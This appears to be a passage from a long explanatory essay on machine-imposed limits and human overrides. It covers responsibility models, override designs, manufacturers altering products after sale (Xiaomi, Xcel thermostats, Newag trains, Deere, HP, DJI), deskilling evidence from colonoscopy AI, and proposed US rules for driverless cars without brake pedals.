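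responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Under this rule, a driver whose car has a hard speed limiter should not be blamed for failing to speed up, because the driver has no authority to do so. A driver who is allowed to cancel emergency braking, but has only half a second to do it, has more authority than ability. The designer has to give that driver more time, not a larger button, or accept that the machine is in control and hold someone else responsible for its mistakes.

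A driver's ability to take control can change during a trip. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count tools and time as part of that ability, and point out that drivers who have lost track of what is happening around them may be unable to use their final authority. A car that alerts such a driver at the last moment hands over authority when the driver is least able to use it.

Air France flight 447 shows how badly displays and controls can reduce pilots' ability to use the authority they have. After the computers removed their stall protection, the pilots had authority over the nose. Elish describes how the angle of attack became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through his stick what the other was doing, and at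 one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

The rule is a better test of fairness than of safety. On Qantas 72, the captain had ability without authority, and passengers were injured. The rule permits this as long as nobody holds the captain responsible.

### How much the person really decides

People can also have the final say over a machine and still decide very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this using entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. They ask how uncertain the final action is before anyone knows the machine's output, and how much of that uncertainty remains afterwards. The fraction that remains is the human's share of causal responsibility:

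human share = entropy of the action once the machine's output is known ÷ entropy of the action

Suppose a machine recommends "go" and "stop" equally often, and the operator follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. The human share is about 29%. If the operator follows 99% of each, the share falls to about 8%.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person makes every final decision. They compare the machine's sensitivity, the standard measure of how well it tells targets from non-targets, with the person's. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the human share drops below 20%, and above three times, it is close to zero. Requiring the person to approve each attack gives the same result as letting the person veto it, if time is not a factor.

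These figures assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and values each outcome as its designers do. If the person's threshold for acting differs from the machine's by a factor of more than ten, the human share can rise to 40–50%, even when the machine is three times as sensitive. An operator who cares much more than the designer about avoiding false attacks has good reason to depart from the machine's advice.

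A high share does not mean the person is making good decisions, because an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The share is also an average, so a pilot who correctly overrules a computer once in 10,000 decisions would score close to zero, even if that one decision saved an aircraft. Still, the model is a good reason to doubt a manufacturer who cites an approval button as proof that a human was in control.

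### Who gets the blame

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated share of responsibility with the blame people assigned at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. The signal is false about once in 4,000 times. Operators estimated that their own memory of whether a tank was empty would be right about 90% of the time.

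Even when the operator believes a tank still contains milk, the signal is right 99.8% of the time. An unnecessary trip to look inside costs about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,040. Obeying a signal he doubts therefore costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with almost 750 for checking. He should always obey, so his calculated share is zero.

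The researchers then gave five employees a hypothetical case in which an operator obeyed a false signal and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned the worker little responsibility. The other four, including the quality manager and the chief financial officer, held him largely or fully responsible.

Douer and colleagues acknowledge that these responses are anecdotal. The managers also had a reasonable point. In the imagined case, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. The operator could have called him to check for much less than 750 shekels, but the calculation that the operator contributed nothing did not include this option.

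The same problem appears after serious accidents, when a person can become what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing the blame for a system they barely controlled. Soon after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash. But Elish points out that automatic braking software had been disabled, and that federal investigators later described a failure to classify the pedestrian correctly.

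Rules can place the blame on the operator before anything goes wrong. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that if the handover fails, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame when a machine fails. Newspapers blamed the Therac-25 overdoses on a computer, and Elish attributes this partly to the months of investigation before the accidents became widely known. Her cases show that operators can be blamed, but not how often this happens. They also suggest a drawback of overrides that the simple rule leaves out. An override that nobody could have used in time prevents no harm, but it gives people a reason to ask why the operator didn't use it.

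### Designs between a hard limit and a free override

Making an override somewhat harder to use can discourage people from bypassing correct blocks, but it is difficult to do this without also stopping them from bypassing mistaken ones.

A timed override, such as the 15-second button in New York's city vehicles, restores the limit automatically, so a driver cannot switch it off in the morning and forget to turn it back on. The period has to suit the task. If overtaking a long lorry takes 20 seconds, a 15-second override could end while the car is still in the wrong lane.

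Overruling the machine with extra force is faster because the operator only has to push harder on a control already in use. Muslim and Itoh, in *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, compared a steering wheel that resisted a dangerous lane change with a system that cancelled the driver's steering. In their simulator, drivers reacted earlier and made fewer errors with the resisting wheel. De Winter and colleagues explain that such forces are meant to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the machine's errors. They conclude that in moderately complex surroundings, sharing control this way works better than handing it back and forth, but in simple ones it works worse.

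However, the force a driver uses is weak evidence that the driver is right. Someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake could press hard enough in panic to overcome a stiff pedal, and this would be mistaken for a deliberate override.

A second person's consent is a stronger check. Suppose two people must agree, and each independently behaves like the operator in the first example. They would push through only 1% of unsafe commands, but rescue only 25% of false blocks. With the same harms, the best design would depend on how often the limit is right:

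| Share of blocks that are correct | Best design |
|---|---|
| Below about 96.5% | One person can override |
| About 96.5% to 99.6% | Two people must agree |
| Above about 99.6% | Hard limit |

A second person helps only if there is time to ask them and they can judge independently. Two people looking at the same faulty display may make the same mistake. The supervisor in the cheese factory would have been an ideal second person because he knew when the tank had been filled. A passenger asked to approve a driver's emergency manoeuvre would mainly cause delay.

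Recording overrides does not slow the operator down. It may discourage careless ones, and it shows designers where their limit is wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want systems to log the relevant human decisions, including those about design and policy, so that investigators can trace an outcome back to them. The log should also store what the machine sensed and displayed at the time, because a record of only the operator's button press would make it easier to blame the operator.

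### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. A driver who overrides a speed limiter arrives sooner, while a pedestrian bears much of the risk. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that pedestrians near automated vehicles did not choose to be involved in the vehicles' use. The rule could give more weight to harm to bystanders, but how much more is a moral judgement that crash statistics cannot settle.

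It also leaves out consent. The values of *q*, *r* and *s* could be the same for a driver who chose a car with a limiter, an employee whose company fitted one, and an offender under a court order, but their grounds for complaint would differ. Consent can also be a reason to make a limit hard to override. Somebody who asks for an alcohol interlock while sober may want it because it will stop them from starting the car after drinking, and an easy override would defeat that purpose.

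Finally, the rule places no value on deciding for oneself. The drivers in Inagaki's simulator resisted a computer that was never wrong. With *q* equal to 1, the rule always favors a hard limit if anyone would use an override, so the drivers' objection doesn't affect the result. The rule could include a penalty for each decision that the machine takes away, whether or not the machine is right. With the earlier numbers, that penalty would have to exceed a tenth of the harm of an unsafe command before an override was better. Many people might set the penalty that high for a seat-belt interlock, where the risk is mostly their own, but not for a speed limiter outside a school.

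## What changes when a manufacturer can alter the limits after sale?

A buyer can judge only the limits a car has at the time of purchase, because the manufacturer may still be able to change them after it no longer owns the car. In the spring of 2025, owners of the Xiaomi SU7 Ultra, a Chinese electric saloon with 1,548 horsepower, found that a software update had left them with about 900, although the motors were unchanged.

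### How a maker keeps control of something it has sold

Before sending out an over-the-air update, the manufacturer signs the new software with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The car downloads the file over a mobile network, and one of its computers checks the code using a matching key stored in the car. If the code is valid, the computer overwrites the old software in the relevant controllers, such as the one that limits the current the motors draw. Otherwise, it discards the file.

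This check keeps criminals from installing software on other people's cars. Owners don't have the secret key either, so the check also keeps them from installing their own software, and often from going back to an earlier version.

With remote authorisation, a product needs a company's permission before it will do certain things. A thermostat may take its setting from an electricity company's server and not respond to the buttons on the wall, and a tractor may need a code from its maker before new software can be installed. If the company shuts down the server, the product can lose a function even though nobody has altered it.

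Makers can also pair parts with a particular machine. Each electronic part has an identity number, and the main controller works only with parts whose numbers are on its list. Even if a mechanic installs a sound replacement, it will not work until someone with the maker's software adds its number. Pairing makes stolen parts harder to sell and can ensure that a technician calibrates a new sensor, but it also lets whoever holds the software block repairs that need a paired part.

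An owner can sell or scrap the machine, but what it will do depends on keys, servers and lists that belong to the manufacturer. This sometimes works in the owner's favour. In 2017, Tesla temporarily lifted a software limit for some drivers fleeing Hurricane Irma in Florida, letting them use extra battery capacity already installed in their cars.

### Xiaomi takes back 650 horsepower

Smy reports in *Chinese brand apologises to buyers after halving EV's power via remote update* that version 1.7.0 of the SU7 Ultra's software capped the motors at 662 kilowatts instead of 1,154, a cut of about 43%. To restore full power, an owner had to set a qualifying lap time at a racetrack approved by Xiaomi, confirmed by the car's own data. The update also added a one-minute wait before drivers could use launch control, the function for the fastest possible start. The car could no longer reach 100 km/h in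 under two seconds or a top speed of 350 km/h, two claims Xiaomi had used to sell it.

Xiaomi defended the limit on safety grounds, saying the full output was meant for circuits, with suitable tyres and preparation. That is a reasonable argument for a car this powerful, since many of the people it could endanger on public roads never bought one. But 900 horsepower is still several times what a family car has, and a lap time doesn't measure how carefully somebody drives. An owner who passed the test would apparently have had full power on ordinary roads too.

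Owners objected mainly that Xiaomi had not consulted them. According to Dao Insights, the company apologised on the social network Weibo on the night of 7 May, saying it had meant to make driving safer but had failed to consult users fully or explain the feature clearly. It also removed the limits.

In the same post, Xiaomi apologised for a carbon-fibre bonnet whose vents did less than some buyers had expected. It restored the horsepower with another software change, but it could not fix the bonnet remotely. Instead, it let customers still waiting for their cars switch to an aluminium bonnet and gave the others 20,000 loyalty points.

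If Xiaomi had advertised the track test from the start, the same limit would have caused much less trouble, because buyers could have considered it before buying the car. The SU7 Ultra's owners also had unusual bargaining power. They had just bought the flagship of a company that wanted more customers, and the dispute topped Weibo's trending list. Owners of a discontinued eight-year-old model would probably find it harder to get an update withdrawn.

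### Thermostats in a power shortage

On 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver reached the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), and Colorado's electricity system unexpectedly lost some of its generation. The power company Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 customers' thermostats to reduce air-conditioning demand. The company had not done this before in the six years of its thermostat programme, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022).

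The Denver customers had agreed in advance to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when the grid was under strain. In return they received a $100 credit and $25 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). They could normally override the adjustment, but not in an energy emergency, when the soft limit became a hard one.

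Tony Talarico found his thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message about an energy emergency. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), according to KGUN 9's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during energy emergency*. An Xcel executive replied that the programme was voluntary and customers had joined for the incentives.

There is a good reason to remove the override in a shortage. Suppose the lock saves an average of one kilowatt per home, or 22 megawatts in all. A household that overrides it gets a cool living room and adds back one kilowatt, which is too little to affect the grid. If half the households do the same, 11 megawatts of the saving is lost. The simple rule for overrides would not account for this, because the harm depends on how many other people override the lock at the same time. A blackout would also affect the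 great majority of Xcel's roughly 1.3 million customers in the state, who had not enrolled and had received no credit.

The consent was real but imperfect. Customers who had overridden the thermostat every summer for years could easily have forgotten that one day they might not be able to. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Talarico was at his partner's home, so the person pressing the buttons may not have been the one who enrolled. A house at 88°F is merely unpleasant for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone old or ill. A lock that released above a set indoor temperature would keep much of the energy saving while letting those households adjust their thermostats.

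### Polish trains that would not restart

Trains serviced at independent workshops in Poland began failing to start. Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) had won contracts to overhaul Impuls trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag. Its mechanics finished the work and found nothing wrong, but could not get the trains to move. RAILTARGET reports that when SPS coupled a working train to a stranded one to tow it out of the workshop, the working train stopped too. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

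Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation contained no mention of one. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand zlotys a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' computers and worked out what it did.

The researchers reported that the software locked a train under certain conditions, for example when it had stood idle for a set number of days, as trains do during an overhaul, or when it was at particular satellite coordinates. Dziennik Gazeta Prawna's *Newag pozywa Dragon Sector za zhakowanie swych pociągów* reports that these coordinates included SPS's hall. The researchers got the trains running again.

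A maker might have an innocent reason to count idle days, since a train that has stood for weeks may need a check before it carries passengers. A list of competitors' workshops is much harder to explain that way. If the researchers are right, the lock was an interlock whose condition had nothing to do with danger, and it protected Newag's share of a repair market that TVN24's *Newag kontra hakerzy. Zarzucili spółce celowe wyłączanie pociągów, teraz dostali pozew* values at hundreds of millions of zlotys a year. The railway companies could not accept or refuse the lock because they did not know it existed, and to a mechanic it looked like a breakdown.

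Newag denies all of this. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, the company commissioned an audit from an expert at a scientific institution, who did not confirm that the locks existed. Newag regards the hackers' theories as refuted and says it had told the authorities that it suspected unauthorised changes to the trains' software.

The audit settles the question only if the expert examined the same copies of the code as Dragon Sector, because a train's software can change between workshop visits. Zbigniew Krüger, the lawyer for SPS and the researchers, told Dziennik Gazeta Prawna that trains sent back to Newag came out with different code, and that the accounting firm Deloitte had observed some of the copying. He represents one side, but a court can test his claim by comparing the files. Poland's national computer emergency team has judged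 the researchers' findings credible.

No court has yet decided who is right. In June 2024, prosecutors in Kraków said they were investigating whether somebody had installed blocking software on several dozen Impuls trains without authorisation. Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) puts the claims at more than 6.4 million zlotys in Warsaw, for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, largely for damage to Newag's reputation. Newag has also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had raised questions about the trains, so that it can take her to court. The parliamentary committee was due to consider the request but cancelled the sitting.

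### Who may restart a John Deere tractor

Modern diesel tractors have a system that cleans their exhaust. If the system reports a fault and nobody fixes it, the software reduces the engine's power until the tractor can do little useful work, which farmers call limp mode. This limit helps protect the public from air pollution. But for years, a farmer who had fixed the fault could still need an authorised Deere dealer to restore the power, because only dealers had the full version of the software needed to do so.

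Judging a limit therefore means asking who may lift it as well as whether it has a good purpose. A farmer could support the rule that reduces power, because it protects the public, and still resent the rule about who may lift that limit, because it decided who got paid for a technician's visit.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two states sued Deere for monopolising repairs, and three more states joined later. Engadget's *FTC sues John Deere over ‘unfair corporate tactics’ and ‘high repair costs’* (2025) reports farmers' complaint that they could do basic repairs themselves, but the computers kept the machine locked until a licensed technician unlocked it through software. Deere had promised the American Farm Bureau Federation in 2023 that it would share its tools, but the lawsuit alleged that it was still withholding the complete tool.

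Deere called the case baseless. According to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, it argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly. Those services come from its dealers, which are mostly independent businesses. That arrangement does not help a farmer whose combine stops during harvest and who can get the software only from a dealer.

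The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. The settlement requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years, on fair and reasonable terms. The FTC says these include the ability to pair new electronic parts and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. An appendix to the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) adds the ability to disable or reset any electronic lock or immobiliser for a repair. Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order needed a judge's signature to have the force of law, but Deere agreed to follow it in the meantime.

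Deere had to make most of the tools available immediately. National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* (2026) explains that offline reprogramming, which matters in fields without a mobile signal, was due by 31 December 2026. A few Deere models have engines from another manufacturer, identified in the order only as Company A, and farmers will be able to reprogram those engine controllers only after that company consents.

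Deere had already agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a separate lawsuit by farmers, with no finding of wrongdoing. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that this leaves roughly $395 each for more than 200,000 farmers after legal fees, and quotes a repair campaigner who said that would not cover one dealer visit. Actual payments depend on how many hours of dealer labour each farmer bought.

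### Printers that stop accepting cheaper ink

In September 2016, many HP OfficeJet printers began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges, including cartridges they had accepted the day before. The printers check the response of a small chip on each cartridge. Months earlier, HP had distributed software that would change which responses the printers accepted, starting on a set date. After complaints, HP apologised for communicating badly and offered an optional update without the check. It kept the practice, which it calls Dynamic Security, on later models.

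HP has a financial motive because, like many printer makers, it sells the machine cheaply and earns its money on ink. In a January 2024 interview, its chief executive, Enrique Lores, described a customer who doesn't use HP's supplies as a bad investment. He also gave a security reason, saying that a cartridge could carry a virus into the printer and from there into a company's network.

His warning had some basis, because a researcher in HP's bug-hunting programme had found that a reprogrammed chip on a non-HP cartridge could exploit a flaw in a printer's software. But nobody has shown criminals doing this to real customers, and HP could fix the flaw by correcting the software that reads the chip. Rejecting every rival's cartridge also blocks the harmless ones, presumably almost all of them.

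Buyers who read the packaging of a newer HP printer can learn that it is meant to work only with cartridges that use HP's chips, so some of them have agreed to this limit, if only weakly. Refusing it is awkward because the same download contains both the commercial limit and security fixes. An owner who turns off updates to keep using cheap ink may also miss those fixes.

### DJI hands the decision back

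DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, loosened its limits. For about ten years, its software had kept drones from taking off or flying near places such as major airports unless the operator obtained an unlock. On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that it was removing these blocks in the United States. The app would instead display Federal Aviation Administration data and warn operators about restricted airspace without stopping them from flying.

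DJI said it had introduced the blocks voluntarily, when small drones were new and regulators needed time to write rules. American law did not require them, and DJI argued that the final decision belonged to the operator, who is legally responsible for the flight. American drones now also have to broadcast their identity and position, which helps the authorities find an offender afterwards. Police and rescue crews with permission to fly had also sometimes lost time getting an unlock.

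Four days earlier, a hobbyist's DJI drone had struck an aircraft fighting the fires in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing, which put the aircraft out of service. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, criticised the change and said there was strong evidence that the blocks had contributed to aviation safety. The blocks were still in place when the collision happened, so it doesn't show what removing them would do. They had evidently failed to stop at least one dangerous flight, but it is hard to count how many others they had stopped.

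Xiaomi's update took something away from its customers, while DJI's gave its customers more freedom but reduced protection for aircraft pilots and airline passengers, who had no account with DJI and could not decline the update. Letting operators refuse a limit therefore does little to show that everyone affected has agreed.

### Safety, security and liability

Manufacturers usually defend their control over repairs and updates by citing safety. In its statement in Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute* (2026), Deere spoke of preserving its ability to support "equipment safety", and Newag has argued in court papers that outsiders who interfere with a train's code could endanger passengers. A badly altered brake controller certainly could endanger them. But Newag's own copyright suit states that the Dragon Sector researchers installed no modified software, so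 their work did not create that danger.

The FTC has taken a side by suing Deere, but it first invited manufacturers to make their case for restricting repairs. *Nixing the Fix*, its 2021 report to Congress, found scant evidence to support their justifications. The Deere settlement shows that a company can share repair tools and keep some safeguards. It lists confirming who is using the software and calibrating machines to factory specifications, and it does not entitle anyone to set the engine however they like.

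The security argument is stronger for updates than for locks. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted owners a USB stick with the repair, because it could not send the software to the cars directly. Many owners probably never installed it. An over-the-air update would have reached far more cars within days. However, the researchers got in through the car's mobile connection, and a system that can change every car at once is an attractive target for attackers, since signing the updates does not protect the cars if someone steals the key.

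Manufacturers also worry that people will blame them for a machine somebody else has altered. The concern is fair in a factory or a courtroom, where it may take months to establish what the software was doing on the day of an accident. A tamper-resistant record of who installed what would address most of this concern, and would help independent mechanics as much as manufacturers. Remote control can even expose a manufacturer to more blame, because a company that could have corrected a known fault overnight will find it harder to explain why it did not.

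None of these arguments covers the printer or, if the allegations are true, the trains. They support letting a maker repair a dangerous fault quickly, but give much less support to letting it withdraw something the buyer paid for or choose who may repair the product.

### Zittrain's tethered appliances

Jonathan Zittrain, an American legal scholar, anticipated much of this in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He called the personal computers of that time *generative* because anyone could write software for them without asking the maker, and people used that freedom to produce things the maker had never imagined. He contrasted them with *tethered appliances*, such as digital video recorders and the first iPhone, which stayed connected to their makers and could be changed at will by the maker but not by the owner.

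Zittrain expected people to choose tethered appliances without companies having to force them. The openness that let a student write a useful program also let a criminal write a virus, and he thought users who were tired of viruses would choose the safer, closed device. That might be the right choice for an individual buyer, but it would later harm everyone by leaving fewer machines on which outsiders could try something new.

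Zittrain's other warning is that once a maker can alter every device it has sold, a court or a ministry can order it to. His main example was a patent dispute between TiVo and EchoStar, two American companies whose boxes recorded television. In 2006 a federal judge in Texas ruled for TiVo and ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing boxes, including those already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, so the boxes kept working, but nobody doubted that EchoStar could have carried it out. The customers were not parties to the case. With an older machine, a court could have stopped further sales or awarded damages, but disabling the machines already sold would have required somebody to visit each house.

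He also described the FBI's attempt to use a car's built-in emergency phone system to listen to conversations inside the car. An appeals court ruled against the FBI in 2003, largely because the eavesdropping kept the emergency service from working. The court might have allowed it if the service had still worked during the eavesdropping.

Zittrain was writing mainly about information, and his preference for open devices does not easily apply to machines that can crush or run over a bystander. Few people want the driver behind them to experiment with the car's brakes. The Deere case also complicates his second warning, because there the government used the courts to reduce a manufacturer's control over its products.

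His point about enforcement carries over better. He argued that people who evade a bad rule limit the damage it can do and show lawmakers that something is wrong with it. American drivers who hated the seat-belt interlock of 1974 could look for a mechanic willing to disconnect it while Congress was still receiving complaints. If the interlock had been in signed software, a mechanic with pliers could not have disabled it.

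## Does control pass to software step by step, and can it be taken back?

American drivers noticed the seat-belt interlock at once because their cars would not start. A slower change might meet less resistance. According to one common argument, people hand control to software in steps that each seem too small or too sensible to fight, and by the time they object, they can no longer manage without it. Some writers on AI make a similar argument about whole societies, which they call gradual disempowerment. For everyday machines, the argument has four premises:

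1. A warning becomes a default, so the machine acts unless the operator objects.
2. The default becomes a limit that the operator cannot set aside.
3. People lose the skill or the means to do without the machine.
4. The manufacturer removes the manual control because hardly anyone uses it.

The full sequence is less likely than any single step in it. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, all four would happen about 24% of the time.

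### Do warnings turn into limits?

Speed assistance is now a default in Europe, but European law prevents it from becoming a hard limit. Legislators could change that rule, though they would have to do so publicly.

Some soft limits have hardened, as Xcel's thermostat settings did in the Colorado energy emergency and the Therac-25's pauses did after the overdoses. The Therac-25 change corrected a soft limit that had failed to protect patients, so a stricter limit is not in itself a sign that people are gradually losing control.

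Companies and regulators can also loosen or delay rules. DJI turned its flight blocks back into warnings. American regulators have moved to give carmakers two more years to meet an automatic emergency braking requirement, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Warnings can become limits, but these cases give no reason to think they usually do.

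### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about lost skill comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* sets out her reasoning. Designers automate a job because people make mistakes at it, but they build in mistakes of their own. They also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

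In a highly automated plant, the operator has to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. Even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for hours when nothing happens. The operator has also had less practice, yet taking over may demand more skill than the old manual job did, because something has usually gone wrong by then. Operators who ran the plant by hand before automation can draw on their old skills, but their successors may never have learned them.

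Bainbridge's argument applies less directly to limits than to automation that does the whole job. A driver with a speed limiter still steers, brakes and chooses a speed below the cap. People under a limit lose practice in the skills used at the edge of the machine's range, such as sensing that a wing is about to stall, and they need those skills only if the limit disappears. The limit did disappear on Air France 447, but the accident alone cannot show whether the pilots had lost those skills or had never fully learned them.

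### How fast does a skill fade?

De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which 300 people practised holding a model aeroplane level and on target while disturbances pushed it off course. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. They returned for a test between one day and two years later. Those who had been away for a year or more at first did worse than they had at the end of practice, but regained that level in about 15 minutes.

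A fifteen-minute recovery is quick enough for most purposes, but a pilot who loses envelope protection in flight may not have that long. According to the review, people also forget step-by-step procedures sooner than steering skills of this kind. That is a problem for any override that depends on remembering a sequence, such as finding the cable under a car's carpet that opens the door.

Evidence from working pilots is thinner. In a 2016 simulator study, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that short-haul airline pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who probably make fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew aircraft of different weights, and the long-haul pilots may have had less manual practice to begin with. De Winter and colleagues call the evidence for deskilling correlational. To prove deskilling, researchers would have to persuade one group to give up automation for a long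 time while another kept using it. Even without that proof, the FAA asked airlines in 2017 to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow.

### What happened to the endoscopists

Colonoscopy provides a more direct test. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The software takes over part of the search, but it doesn't limit the doctor, who can ignore the marks.

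*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software. Once introduced, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

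The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not rule out other changes over those months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and shifts in the mix of patients among the possible explanations, and identifies no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare for a firm comparison.

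A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

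| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the doctors ended up with lower rates than they started with, five with higher rates, and two with about the same.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. In an experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help. A doctor might carry that habit into the next day's unassisted examinations and lose it after a few weeks without AI.

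The Norwegian trial may also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial would not have detected a loss confined to polyps smaller than 5 mm either. A temporary loss seems more likely than a permanent one, but all these doctors had learned to search without AI. Neither study included doctors who had learned the job with the machine already there, like the successors in Bainbridge's argument.

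Even if doctors do lose skill, the software could still be worth using. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, although some later studies of routine practice found no benefit. If doctors find more adenomas with the software than they would alone, patients lose out mainly when it is off. This gives hospitals a reason never to switch it off, but then their doctors would get no unassisted practice.

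### Do people take more risks when a machine helps them?

People can come to depend on a machine without losing any skill, because they change what they use it for. Researchers call this *behavioural adaptation*. De Winter and colleagues give the example of ships that travelled faster once they had radar. In a driving simulator, people also drove faster with adaptive cruise control than when they controlled the speed themselves. In both cases, operators gave up some of the extra safety to go faster. A shipping company that bases its timetable on the speeds radar allows cannot switch the radar off without running late, however well its captains navigate by eye.

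The New York speed-limiter trial found little sign of adaptation, which some researchers regard as universal. The device allowed minor speeding, so drivers could have done more of it to make up for lost time, but it rose only among vehicles with bad records, and only slightly. The trial measured only speed, so drivers may have adapted in ways it could not detect, such as paying less attention.

Emergency braking may leave drivers even less room to adapt. De Winter and colleagues argue that no driver keeps a foot on the accelerator and trusts the brakes to come on at the last moment. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the other cases. Radar and cruise control help throughout a journey, so operators can benefit from relying on them, while an emergency brake helps only when a crash is close.

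### A car without a brake pedal

American rules require a foot pedal for a car's main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. On 26 June 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, proposed dropping both requirements for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Automated cars with manual controls would still have to meet all the existing rules, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

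Under a proposed US rule, driverless vehicles would have to stop within the same distance as other cars. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that testers would measure that distance from the moment the computer sends its braking command, instead of from when a foot presses the pedal. An onboard computer would have to control the brakes, so a company could not rely only on signals from a remote centre.

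NHTSA's main reason is that the old standards assumed a human driver. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called such requirements "pointless barriers to innovative designs" and said that removing them would ultimately reduce crashes. Mondaq's article adds the safety concern that a passenger could interfere with the automated driving by pressing a pedal accidentally or as a prank.

AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle licensing and traffic enforcement in the United States and Canada, objected that police and rescue crews need manual brakes in an emergency, especially when a vehicle has stopped working. It also noted that the agency was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. This omission is serious because a stop button could give passengers some control without letting their braking conflict with the computer's.

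The stopping-distance test also doesn't check whether the computer decides to brake when it should, which is the harder part of braking. It only measures how far the car travels after that decision. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that NHTSA had not yet proposed any standard for how well automated systems must drive. The agency says it is developing one and can order recalls in the meantime.

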